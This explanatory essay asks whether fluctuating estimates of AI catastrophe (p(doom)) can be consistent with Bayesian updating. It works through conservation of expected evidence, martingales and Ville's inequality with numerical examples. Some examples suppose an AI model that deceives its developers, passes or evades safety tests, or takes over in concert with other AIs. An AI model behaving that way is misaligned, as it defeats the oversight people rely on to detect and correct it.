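# Volatile estimates of AI catastrophe: are fluctuating credences compatible with Bayesian updating?

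## What is a stated probability of doom, and in what ways does it vary?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term originated among the rationalists, a community of bloggers and researchers around the website LessWrong, where a commenter seems to have used it as early as 2009. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning of the dangers. In October 2026, the economist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Published figures run from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

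Many of these people also change their own estimates from year to year, and a few admit that their answer depends on the day. Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief change, limits how a rational person's estimate can change. To apply those limits, we need to know what the number represents and exactly which claim it applies to.

### A number for a belief

A stated p(doom) expresses, or should express, a credence, which is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credences to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim should find $20 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. That credence is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the claim. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so for p(doom) the ticket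 only helps clarify what the number means.

A stated probability of doom is a credence, not a frequency. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, compares it to a spectator's guess that a team is 20% likely to win a match against a side it has never played. It also doesn't come from a tested model. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) criticize it for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and warn policymakers not to treat such figures like other quantitative forecasts. They may well be right about policy, but whether a guess is consistent with the same person's guess last week is a separate question from how much authority it deserves.

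A credence is also distinct from a feeling, so a person who puts the probability of doom at 5% may be more frightened than one who puts it at 50%. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* discusses belief and its relatives as attitudes that represent how things are and that one can ascribe to a person without ascribing any emotion.

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing credences in response to evidence. It sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by the same factor so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ana has a credence of 20% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She is waiting to hear whether a safety test will catch a new model deceiving its developers. She thinks the test is 60% likely to catch the model doing this if AI will cause such a catastrophe, and 30% likely if it will not.

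If we divide her credence into 100 equal slices, catastrophe occurs in 20, and the test catches deception in 12 of those. The other 80 slices are safe, and the test catches deception in 24 of them. When the test catches deception, she discards every slice in which it doesn't. Catastrophe occurs in 12 of the remaining 36 slices, so her credence in catastrophe rises from 20% to 33%.

The same sum is quicker in odds:

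new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For Ana it is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so her odds go from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is one chance in three. If the test had come back clean, the ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.7, and her odds would have fallen to 1 to 7, a credence of 12.5%.

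The rule determines how Ana should update her credence, but not what it should have been at the start. Her friend Ben starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. He agrees with her about how strong the test's evidence is, so he applies the same ratio of 2 and ends just under 4%. Neither has broken the rule. Bayesians disagree about whether rational starting credences must meet any requirement beyond consistency.

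### Which doom, by when, and on what condition

Ana's claim specified a date and an outcome, but most published estimates are vaguer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts human extinction, permanent disempowerment and civilizational collapse as doom. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the related term "x-risk" only for extinction by AI.

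A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on what they count as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from a web forum of the effective altruism movement, asked readers for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. Only 21 people answered, but about 80% of them did not count a loss of human control in which people otherwise live on. The poll's author does count it. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) is built, the author puts 15% on a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% on humans losing control without one. The author's p(doom) is therefore about 75% if loss of control counts as doom and 15% if it doesn't.

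Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things people may mean by the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, if it does, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. A reader's comment illustrates the confusion with a dialogue in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob gives about 5%, meaning extinction, although he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely. Bob sounds more optimistic than Alice, but he considers disempowerment more likely than she does.

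The deadline attached to an estimate is easily changed in retelling. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline for the same 10% as "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, 10% for the decade would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. The phrase "the next decade" also covers a different period depending on when it is used. It ends in 2036 for someone speaking in 2026 and in 2038 for someone speaking in 2028, so a person who answers the same question in both years is estimating the risk over two different periods.

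Estimates also differ in what they are conditional on. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put 5% on an AI catastrophe by 2070 and 65% on anyone building the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, which implies about 8% for catastrophe if those systems exist (0.05 ÷ 0.65). In a thread that circulates as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky wants the number to be conditional on what people do about the danger. One writer can also hold two figures at once. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an earlier "inside view" of about 37.5%, based on the writer's own chain of arguments, and a figure of 3.38% after the writer adjusted for bias and for factors the chain left out.

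Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, tried to clear this up in 2023 by answering several versions of the question. He defined "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Proposition | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that those AIs build |
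| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% through other causes such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

The rows overlap, since a takeover may or may not kill most people. All of them take into account the efforts people will actually make. Christiano said that if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, his 15% for human-built systems would be more like 50%. In the same year, Futurism's *AI Caramba* quoted him from a podcast as giving a 10–20% chance of takeover with many or most humans dead, while a newspaper headline gave his probability of "doom" as 50%. Nearly all of the spread between 15%, 20%, 46% and 50% comes from differences between the questions, though anyone who saw only the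 figures would think he couldn't make up his mind.

### Disagreement, changed questions and volatility

The best-documented variation in p(doom) is between people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. Each researcher answered only once, so the survey can't show whether any of them would have given the same answer a month later. The median was also 5% in the previous survey, in 2022, but individual estimates could have moved in opposite directions and left the median unchanged.

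Wording also affects the stated probability. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the narrower question cannot warrant a higher probability. Yet its median answer was 10%, twice that for the broader question. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. But a person asked the broader question in spring and the narrower one in autumn might double their answer without changing their mind.

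These differences usually occur together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of a blank for a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Nobody can say how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

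Even one person's estimates may cover different dangers at different times. In Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), the economist Noah Smith explains a tenfold rise in his number, starting with the danger he had mainly been thinking of before. Some of the rise may come from considering more dangers, and some from thinking the original one more likely.

From here on, volatility means how much one person's credence in one fixed proposition changes over time. Ana's move from 20% to 33% is an example, and the reason for it is clear. Ana and Ben's disagreement is not volatility because it is between two people, and Christiano's figures of 22% and 46% are not volatility because they are for different events.

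### Numbers that change from day to day

Christiano warned that the numbers he gives vary from day to day, perhaps 50% on one day, 66% on the next and 33% on another. Sometimes he has considered new evidence in between, he wrote, but normally he has not, and the figures are just an imprecise expression of his belief. He asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He did not tie the three numbers to a particular row of his list, so they could partly reflect changes in the question he was answering, but he did not give that explanation.

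In odds, 33% is 1 to 2, 50% is 1 to 1 and 66% is roughly 2 to 1. Each step doubles the odds, as the failed safety test did for Ana. To get from 33% to 66% by updating, Christiano would have needed two pieces of evidence as strong as that test result.

Carlsmith described something similar in an essay of the same year. On some days he "just can't see how this goes well". On others he has to ask himself what the argument was again, and it strikes him as rather specific that AIs would deceive everyone in concert and then rise up all at once. He added that lots of people report such swings. He describes a degree of concern and gives no figures, so part of the swing may be in dread rather than credence. The AISafety.info explainer treats the pattern as ordinary, saying that people's exact numbers may fluctuate with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have received no relevant information.

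One can read the changes in these reports as learning. News about AI arrives daily, much of it bears on the risk, and nobody keeps track of everything they have absorbed. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a LessWrong post, argues that small changes should be common. On this view, an estimate that never changed would be suspicious.

The other reading is that the changes are a mistake. If Christiano learned nothing relevant between Monday and Thursday, his evidence supports the same credence on both days, so it cannot support both 66% and 33%. The difference then comes from his mood, the argument he happened to have in mind, or the difficulty of turning a vague belief into a number. He says this is usually the case. The numbers alone could not have shown this, because he could also have gone from 50% to 66% to 33% by reading one alarming report and then two equally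 weighty reassuring ones.

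## What does conservation of expected evidence forbid, and what does it allow?

Before Ana hears the result of the safety test, she already knows that her credence in catastrophe will go from 20% to 33.3% if the test catches deception, and to 12.5% if it comes back clean. She can also work out the chance of each result: of her 100 slices, the test catches deception in 36 and comes back clean in 64. The average of her two possible credences, weighted by those chances, is

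0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 12% + 8% = 20%

This is the credence she started with. Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that a current credence always equals the probability-weighted average of the credences one may hold after the next piece of evidence.

### Deriving the theorem

Call the claim H and the evidence E. H can be true together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

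The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is P(H and E) ÷ P(E). Multiplying both sides by P(E) gives P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), and the same goes for "not E". Substituting these into the first line gives

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

This is the law of total probability, which becomes a claim about changing one's mind only when combined with Bayesian updating. A Bayesian who learns E adopts P(H | E) as their new credence, and one who learns that E is false adopts P(H | not E). The right-hand side is then the average of their possible new credences, and the left-hand side is their current credence. Evidence with more than two possible outcomes only adds terms to the sum.

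Equivalently, the expected change is zero. Ana has a 36% chance of gaining 13.3 points and a 64% chance of losing 7.5. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 4.8 points, so the gain and the loss cancel.

Yudkowsky (2007) gave the theorem this name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They held that a wicked life showed a woman's guilt, and that a good life did too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. The theorem rules this out, because if a good life raises the probability that she is a witch, a wicked life must lower it.

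Carlsmith recalls a similar asymmetry in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In 2018, he overheard someone who would accept experimental results as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. For this person, an experiment could raise p(doom) but never lower it, so the expected change from running one would be positive.

The mathematics behind conservation of expected evidence is much older than the name. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry also calls it the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob used the many-step version to prove that, under very general conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs converge to the truth as data accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) fills in the proof, which Doob had barely sketched.

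### From one test to many

A martingale is a sequence of values in which the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is a martingale, and so is a Bayesian's credence in a fixed proposition. The theorem applies at each step, whatever the person's credence is by then, so the expected change over any number of steps is also zero.

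Suppose Ana will hear about a second, equally reliable test. She thinks the results of the two tests are related only through whether the catastrophe is coming. If the first test caught deception, she is at 33.3% and will go to 50% or 22.2%. If the first test was clean, she is at 12.5% and will go to 22.2% or 7.5%. Before either test, her prospects look like this:

| Results | Chance | Final credence | Chance × credence |
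|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests catch deception | 14.4% | 50% | 7.2% |
| One test catches deception | 43.2% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| Neither test catches deception | 42.4% | 7.5% | 3.2% |

The last column adds up to 20%. Before the first test, her expected final credence is 20%, no matter how many tests she goes through.

The history of a Bayesian's credence therefore doesn't help predict its average next change. If Ana has raised her estimate three times in a row, her current estimate already takes into account what she learned each time, and her expected next change is zero.

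### Predictable direction, unpredictable average

People often take the theorem to mean that a Bayesian can't predict which way they will update. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, says almost exactly this. The Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem gives the correct formula but then advises anyone who can anticipate moving in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now".

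Carlsmith corrects this with a newspaper. Suppose you are 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and you are about to open a paper that will tell you for certain. You should be 99% sure that your credence is about to go up. You can't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall all the way to 0%. The likely change is a gain of 1 point and the unlikely one is a loss of 99 points:

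0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

The direction is almost certain and the expected change is still zero.

His second example is about p(doom). He imagines being 80% confident that GPT-6, a distant prospect when he wrote, will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His p(doom) today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%

He thinks there is an 80% chance that he will become more worried, but his estimate would then rise by only 8 points. If the model performs worse than expected, it would fall by 32 points.

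The theorem forbids a mismatch between today's credence and the reactions one expects to have. Carlsmith imagines estimating the risk while the danger still feels abstract. He guesses a 20% chance of doom if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then the model arrives. It is as smart as he expected and nothing about it surprises him, but his gut estimate jumps to 50%. Judged by that later estimate, his earlier figure of 20% for this situation was wrong.

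An inconsistency like this can cost money. While he still holds the 20% figure, he agrees to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs, on the condition that the sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. He expects the ticket to be worth $20 to him then, so the price looks good. When the time comes he values it at $50. The buyer can sell it straight back to him at that price, and he is $20 poorer whether or not the world ends. (We have to pretend that someone could collect.)

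Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his 2021 report. Its figures implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if people built the relevant kind of AI by 2070. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant once he faced machines that surpass humans at science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected his estimate to be 20% at that point, for example, his 65% chance of such systems being built would have required a p(doom) of at least 13% from the start, but he had written 5%. This reasoning assumes that he trusts his future reaction. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of a crash will shoot up on board, but has no reason to raise it beforehand.

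People can often tell which way their credence is more likely to move. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that their current credence usually determines the more likely direction. In January 2022 a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If that forecaster learned the result, the 60% would become 100% with probability 0.6 and 0% with probability 0.4. Learning a little more should usually move the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. In Lewis's example, good news for Macron moves the forecast to 63% and bad news moves it to 54%. For the expected forecast to stay at 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad. Only a forecaster at 50%, or in some similarly balanced position, should expect rises and falls to be equally likely.

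By this reasoning, an AI skeptic should usually expect to grow more skeptical. Carlsmith compares such a person to a scientist who doesn't believe in God and doesn't expect to see him appear in a tower of flames. Every day without flames is slight evidence for her view, so she can expect to become slightly more confident in it over her lifetime. If an AI skeptic keeps getting more worried instead, that needs explaining. But this is a rule of thumb and not part of the theorem, since in the GPT-6 example p(doom) is below 50% and will still probably rise.

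### How an estimate can drift for years

Reading the newspaper settles the question all at once. An estimate drifts when evidence arrives repeatedly, and each piece will probably move the estimate slightly in one direction but has a small chance of moving it a lot in the other.

Carlsmith retells an example suggested by Katja Grace, the lead author of the survey of AI researchers. You are in a boat going down a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. You also think there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign after the first mile, which would raise your credence to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign, which would lower your credence to zero.

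So you expect to become more worried about something you think probably won't happen. You then expect to become less worried, because the waterfall will probably be small. The most likely course of your credence, with a probability of 72%, is from 8% to 10% and then to 0%.

Some views about AI fit this pattern. A person may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of killing everyone, and that little evidence about that risk will turn up beforehand. This person can foresee that their p(doom) should rise as AGI gets closer. The pattern depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. If you could tell the waterfall's size from its sound a mile and a half away, your fear might fall before you reached the place where the sign would be. The estimate can also rise only so far. Someone who jumps to 50% after passing the first mile without seeing a sign must have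 learned something else, or their earlier numbers were wrong.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a LessWrong post, describes a drift that can last longer. Suppose that either someone finds a way to make advanced AI safe, at some random moment, or an AI catastrophe follows. For example, suppose a solution has a 50% chance of arriving, is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and doom is certain without it. P(doom) starts at 50%. Out of 100 slices, 50 contain no solution and the other 50 contain one, with five in each year. Five years without a solution rule out 25 of those slices. Doom follows in 50 of the remaining 75, so p(doom) is now 67%.

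In the first year the estimate has a 95% chance of rising by 2.6 points and a 5% chance of falling by 50 points to zero. Similar odds apply in every later year. Most people with these beliefs would see their p(doom) climb year after year without making a mistake.

A fixed yearly hazard works in the opposite direction. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a 6.7% chance of happening in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet. That also gives a 50% chance over ten years. But each year without a catastrophe leaves less of the ten years in which one could happen.

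| Uneventful years so far | P(doom) while waiting for a solution | P(doom) within the ten years under a fixed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 46% |
| 5 | 67% | 29% |
| 9 | 91% | 7% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Two people could start at 50%, live through the same quiet years, and move steadily apart while both update correctly. One would raise their estimate of catastrophe because no rescue had come, while the other would lower theirs because no disaster had happened.

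Lewis points out that questions of the second kind are common on forecasting sites, where people ask whether a war will start or a leader will die before some date. Good forecasters periodically lower their estimates a little just because time has passed. The estimates decline because the deadline stays the same. If Ana asked each year about the *next* ten years, a fixed hazard would give her 50% every time. If the event is human extinction, any surviving record will show only the small declines, because nobody will be around to record the sudden jump to 100% that balances them.

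### Should a trend make you "update all the way"?

Yudkowsky has scorned slow, steady updating. He writes in a Facebook post, quoted by Lewis, that a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while their own beliefs take "a random epistemic walk". Carlsmith is sure that Yudkowsky knows the theorem concerns only the average, but worries that readers won't. Carlsmith also cites a tweet by Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, that tells people to "just update all the way, bro". On this advice, someone whose p(doom) has gone from 10% to 20% to 30% should work out where it is heading and adopt that estimate now.

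In the missing solution example, p(doom) has risen every year for five years and now stands at 67%. That is the right number, because there is still a one in three chance that a solution will arrive in the remaining five years. Anyone who raises their estimate now because the trend points towards 100% is overconfident.

Lewis shows how such overconfidence can look like foresight. Suppose the consensus forecast on each of ten questions is 90%, and that this is accurate, so nine of the events happen. A forecaster who says 99% on all ten will see the consensus move towards them nine times out of ten. Yet their forecasts are less accurate. Their Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome, is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the consensus (lower is better). Their score is worse because the extra penalty on the one miss is larger than the combined reduction on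 the other nine questions.

Sometimes the advice is right. The LessWrong post gives the case of someone who believes that one specific obstacle stands in the way of dangerous AI. If that obstacle turns out not to exist, they should change their estimate at once rather than a few points at a time. Another post, *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*, describes learning about a subject and realizing afterwards that almost any specific fact would have pushed one's opinion the same way. Someone who can see this beforehand is violating the theorem. They can check by listing what they might learn and how they would respond to each item. If every item would raise their p(doom), it is too low today. A rising line on a graph doesn't show a violation, because it leaves out what could have happened but didn't.

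A reader's comment under the first of these posts adds that the trend itself may be the error. Suppose Ana hears that three colleagues have started to worry about AI, and she treats each announcement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds go from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 4, then 4 to 4, then 8 to 4, and her credence rises from 20% to 67%. Then she discovers that all three had read the same report and were repeating it. She has counted one piece of evidence three times, so her credence should return to 33%. If she had followed the trend towards 100%, her error would have been even larger.

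Trends can also reverse. The April 2026 post collects AGI forecasts from people who have published at least two. Most of them moved their expected dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier again. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters define AGI differently and the author rounded the dates of their forecasts. It also concerns when AGI will arrive, not the risk from it. Still, anyone who extended the trend at the end of 2024 would have been wrong about which way most of these forecasters would move in 2025.

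### Whose expectations have to balance?

The average in the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities. Ana expects no average change in her credence because she gives the test a 36% chance of catching deception. Ben, who puts catastrophe at only 2%, gives it a 30.6% chance. He therefore expects Ana's credence to fall slightly, to an average of 18.9% after the test. Ana expects Ben's credence to rise on average from 2% to about 2.15%.

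*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this happens in general. When two coherent Bayesians disagree about a yes-or-no question but agree on how to read the evidence, each expects the evidence to bring the other's credence closer to their own. The more informative the evidence, the larger the shift they expect.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, consider an observer who already knows whether the catastrophe is coming. Someone who knows that it is coming expects the test to catch deception 60% of the time, and so expects Ana to end up at 25% on average. Someone who knows that it isn't coming expects her to end up at 18.75% on average. Ana doesn't know which is true, so she weights the first figure by 20% and the second by 80%, which gives an expected credence of 20%, the same as her current one.

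Hart and Rinott also warn that an observer who knows more than whether a catastrophe will happen may expect Ana's credence to move away from the truth. For instance, an observer who knew that the catastrophe would come from a kind of AI that usually passes safety tests could expect Ana to become *less* worried, even though her fear is justified.

A coherent person who starts from an inaccurate prior (the credences they held before the evidence came in) can still be predictable to someone else. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) show in *Learning About the Long Run* that this predictability can last for decades. They looked at forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019, when the rate fell from around 15% to near zero. Professional forecasters kept predicting rates that were too high, by 0.7 percentage points on average when forecasting four quarters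 ahead. Their errors also tended to repeat, and they tended to revise their forecasts too little.

Economists had usually blamed these errors on irrationality or inattention, though inattention is hard to believe of people who follow interest rates for a living. Farmer and colleagues tried another explanation, that the forecasters were reasoning well but didn't know how interest rates behave in the long run. They built simulated Bayesian forecasters using a model of interest rates with a wide range of possible settings. The simulations started in 1951 with a low probability that rates would move far and stay there. This was reasonable at the time, because the United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard and peacetime rates had been fairly stable. When updated on the real data quarter by quarter, the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of errors as the professionals.

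They learned so slowly because quarterly changes contain very little information about where rates will be in ten years. Very different long-run patterns can produce almost the same short-run movements.

In a further simulation, Farmer and colleagues generated the interest rates themselves, so they knew the true process. When the forecasters' initial beliefs were centred on the truth, the predictable errors disappeared. When the forecasters started out believing that changes in rates fade faster than they really do, they reacted too little to news, as the professionals had, and when they started with the opposite belief, they reacted too much. After 70 years of learning, they were still far from the truth.

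This shows that even 40 years of predictable errors are not enough to prove the real forecasters were irrational. They still may not have been good Bayesians, since people who are slow to change their minds would leave a similar record. Doob's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it guarantees convergence only on a set of possibilities to which the agent's prior gives probability 1, and it sets no time limit.

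An observer who watches Ana's p(doom) rise for five years running is in a similar position. Ana may be reacting too slowly to the evidence, or she may have started from a prior that made events look less likely than they were. Lewis recommends distinguishing the two by looking at a forecaster's record over many questions and checking whether the events they rate at 80% happen about 80% of the time. This check can't be applied to p(doom) alone, because it is a single question and nobody knows the answer yet.

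Once Ana has seen the pattern, she can't defend her estimate by appealing to her prior. If she concludes that people who reason as she does tend to start too low, she has evidence that her own estimate is too low. She would then expect that estimate to rise on average, so she has to raise it now.

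## How likely can a Bayesian think a large swing or repeated reversals are?

Ana's expected change is zero, but her credence may still end up far from 20%. The larger the swing, the less probability she can give it, because a credence can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

Suppose she wonders whether her credence in catastrophe will ever reach 50%. She can pick out every one of her 100 slices in which it does. When it reaches 50%, she thinks catastrophe is at least as likely as not, so catastrophe must occur in at least half of the slices she picked. Only 20 slices contain a catastrophe, so she can have picked at most 40. Her chance of ever reaching 50% is therefore at most 40%.

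### The limit on a single swing

The same reasoning works for any credence p and any higher level q. We follow the credence until it first reaches q, then stop and write down its value. If it never reaches q, we write down its value at the end of the period.

The expected value of the number on paper is p. The credence is a martingale, so its expected next change is zero while we are still following it, and the number doesn't change after we stop. We can't raise or lower the average by choosing when to stop, because we decide using only what the person already knows.

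Let r be the chance of reaching q. With probability r, the number on paper is at least q, and otherwise it is at least 0. So

p ≥ r × q + (1 − r) × 0

and dividing by q gives

r ≤ p ÷ q

The period can be as long as we like, so this limit also covers a credence that someone follows forever.

This is Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville, who proved a more general version in 1939. Doob's maximal inequality is a close relative. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) explains that Ville's inequality strengthens an older result, Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single date chosen beforehand. Ville's inequality applies that limit to all dates together. If Ana checks her credence every morning for ten years, the chance that she will ever find it at 50% is still at most 40%.

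To bound the chance of a fall, we can apply the inequality to the credence that there will be no catastrophe, which is 1 − p. If p falls to a lower level q, this credence rises from 1 − p to 1 − q, and the chance of that is at most (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q).

| Credence now | Level it might reach | Highest possible chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
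| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% |

Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that you should never assign more than a 1 in x chance to your credence growing by a factor of x. At the extreme, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) note in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian at 5% has only a 5% chance of ever reaching 100%.

These are upper limits, and the real chance is often lower. When Ana was waiting for two safety tests, she had only a 14.4% chance of reaching 50%. Otherwise she would end up at 22.2% or 7.5%, and these outcomes account for part of the 20% that her final credences must average. According to the proof in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020), for the chance to equal the limit, a credence must either land exactly on q, without jumping past it, or go to zero without ever reaching q.

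One way to meet both conditions is for the whole change to depend on one piece of evidence. For example, a person at 5% might be about to learn something that will move them to either 10% or 0%, with equal chances. Koolen and colleagues call this a single all-or-nothing attempt.

The limit is also exact if evidence arrives in very small steps until it settles the question. Suppose Ben's credence is 2% and he expects evidence to arrive this way. His credence must pass through 10% if the catastrophe is coming, and it may also do so before falling to zero if the catastrophe isn't coming. His chance of reaching 10% is exactly 20%, made up of a 2% chance that he reaches it and the catastrophe is coming, and an 18% chance that he reaches it in a false alarm. So Ben is making a mistake too if he is sure he will never be that worried.

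A single large swing can therefore be rational if it was unlikely beforehand. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts doom at 10% if GPT-6 is scary smart. When they see such a model, they have a 5% chance of jumping to 99% and a 5% chance of dropping to nearly zero. The jumps to 99% contribute 4.95 points to the average, so the person's credence must average about 5.6% in the remaining 90% of cases. Under Ville's inequality, the chance of jumping to 99% could be as high as 10.1% (10 ÷ 99), about twice the chance in this example.

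Bayesian theory allows a swing from 10% to 99%, but only on very strong evidence. The odds move from 1:9 to 99:1, so the evidence must be 891 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that strong is unusual.

### Going back and forth

Carlsmith concludes from this example that volatility is fine as long as the probability-weighted average of someone's possible future estimates equals their current estimate. A reader of his essay agreed about the example but objected that the conclusion doesn't extend to regular swings between two estimates.

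Suppose Ana is at 20%. Her chance of ever reaching 30% is at most 20 ÷ 30, or 2/3. If she gets there, her chance of returning to 20% is at most 70 ÷ 80, or 7/8. The chance that she completes the whole cycle is at most

2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, or about 58%

Once she is back at 20%, the same limits apply again, whatever happened before. The probability of ten cycles is therefore at most (7/12)^10, or about 0.46%. Overshooting doesn't raise this limit, because if she rises to 40% instead of 30%, she has further to fall, and a return to 20% is even less likely.

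The same method works for other pairs of levels. Each row of this table starts from the lower level:

| Levels | One full cycle | Three cycles | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 21% | at most 94% | at most 83% | at most 54% |
| 20% and 30% | at most 58% | at most 20% | at most 0.46% |
| 33% and 66% | at most 25% | at most 1.6% | at most 0.0001% |

A Bayesian can go up and down by one percentage point many times, but repeated large swings quickly become implausible. If Christiano's day-to-day figures of 33% and 66% were real changes in his credence, then starting from 33%, his chance of going up to 66% and back three times would be at most 1.6%. The reader's example was of someone who expects to feel one of two ways a few times a week for the next year. Even one cycle a week between 20% and 30% would have a chance of less than one in a trillion of continuing for a year.

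Doob's upcrossing inequality also limits the average number of rises from 20% or below to 30% or above. We can prove it with an imaginary trader who buys a ticket from Ana whenever her credence is at 20% or below and sells it back when her credence next reaches 30% or above. The ticket pays $100 if catastrophe occurs. Ana always trades at the price she thinks is fair, so she expects the trader to break even.

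Each completed rise earns the trader at least $10. The trader can lose money only on a last ticket that never reaches $30, and that loss is at most $20. For the trader to break even on average, the expected number of rises can't be more than two. If Ana also expects to learn eventually whether the catastrophe is coming, the trader will be left with a worthless ticket only if it isn't, which has an 80% chance. The expected loss is then at most $16, and the expected number of rises is at most 1.6.

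Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, apply this kind of mathematics to changes of mind. They use Dubins' inequality, which limits the chance of repeated rises. The limit shrinks by a constant factor with each rise, and for ten rises from 20% to 30% it is 1.7%. This is weaker than the reader's limit because the inequality also covers quantities that can grow without bound, so it doesn't account for the chance that a credence never falls back from 30% to 20%. Leike and Hutter attribute a stronger limit for beliefs to a 2013 result by Davis, which covers swings of at least a given size, even if the swings don't return to the same two levels.

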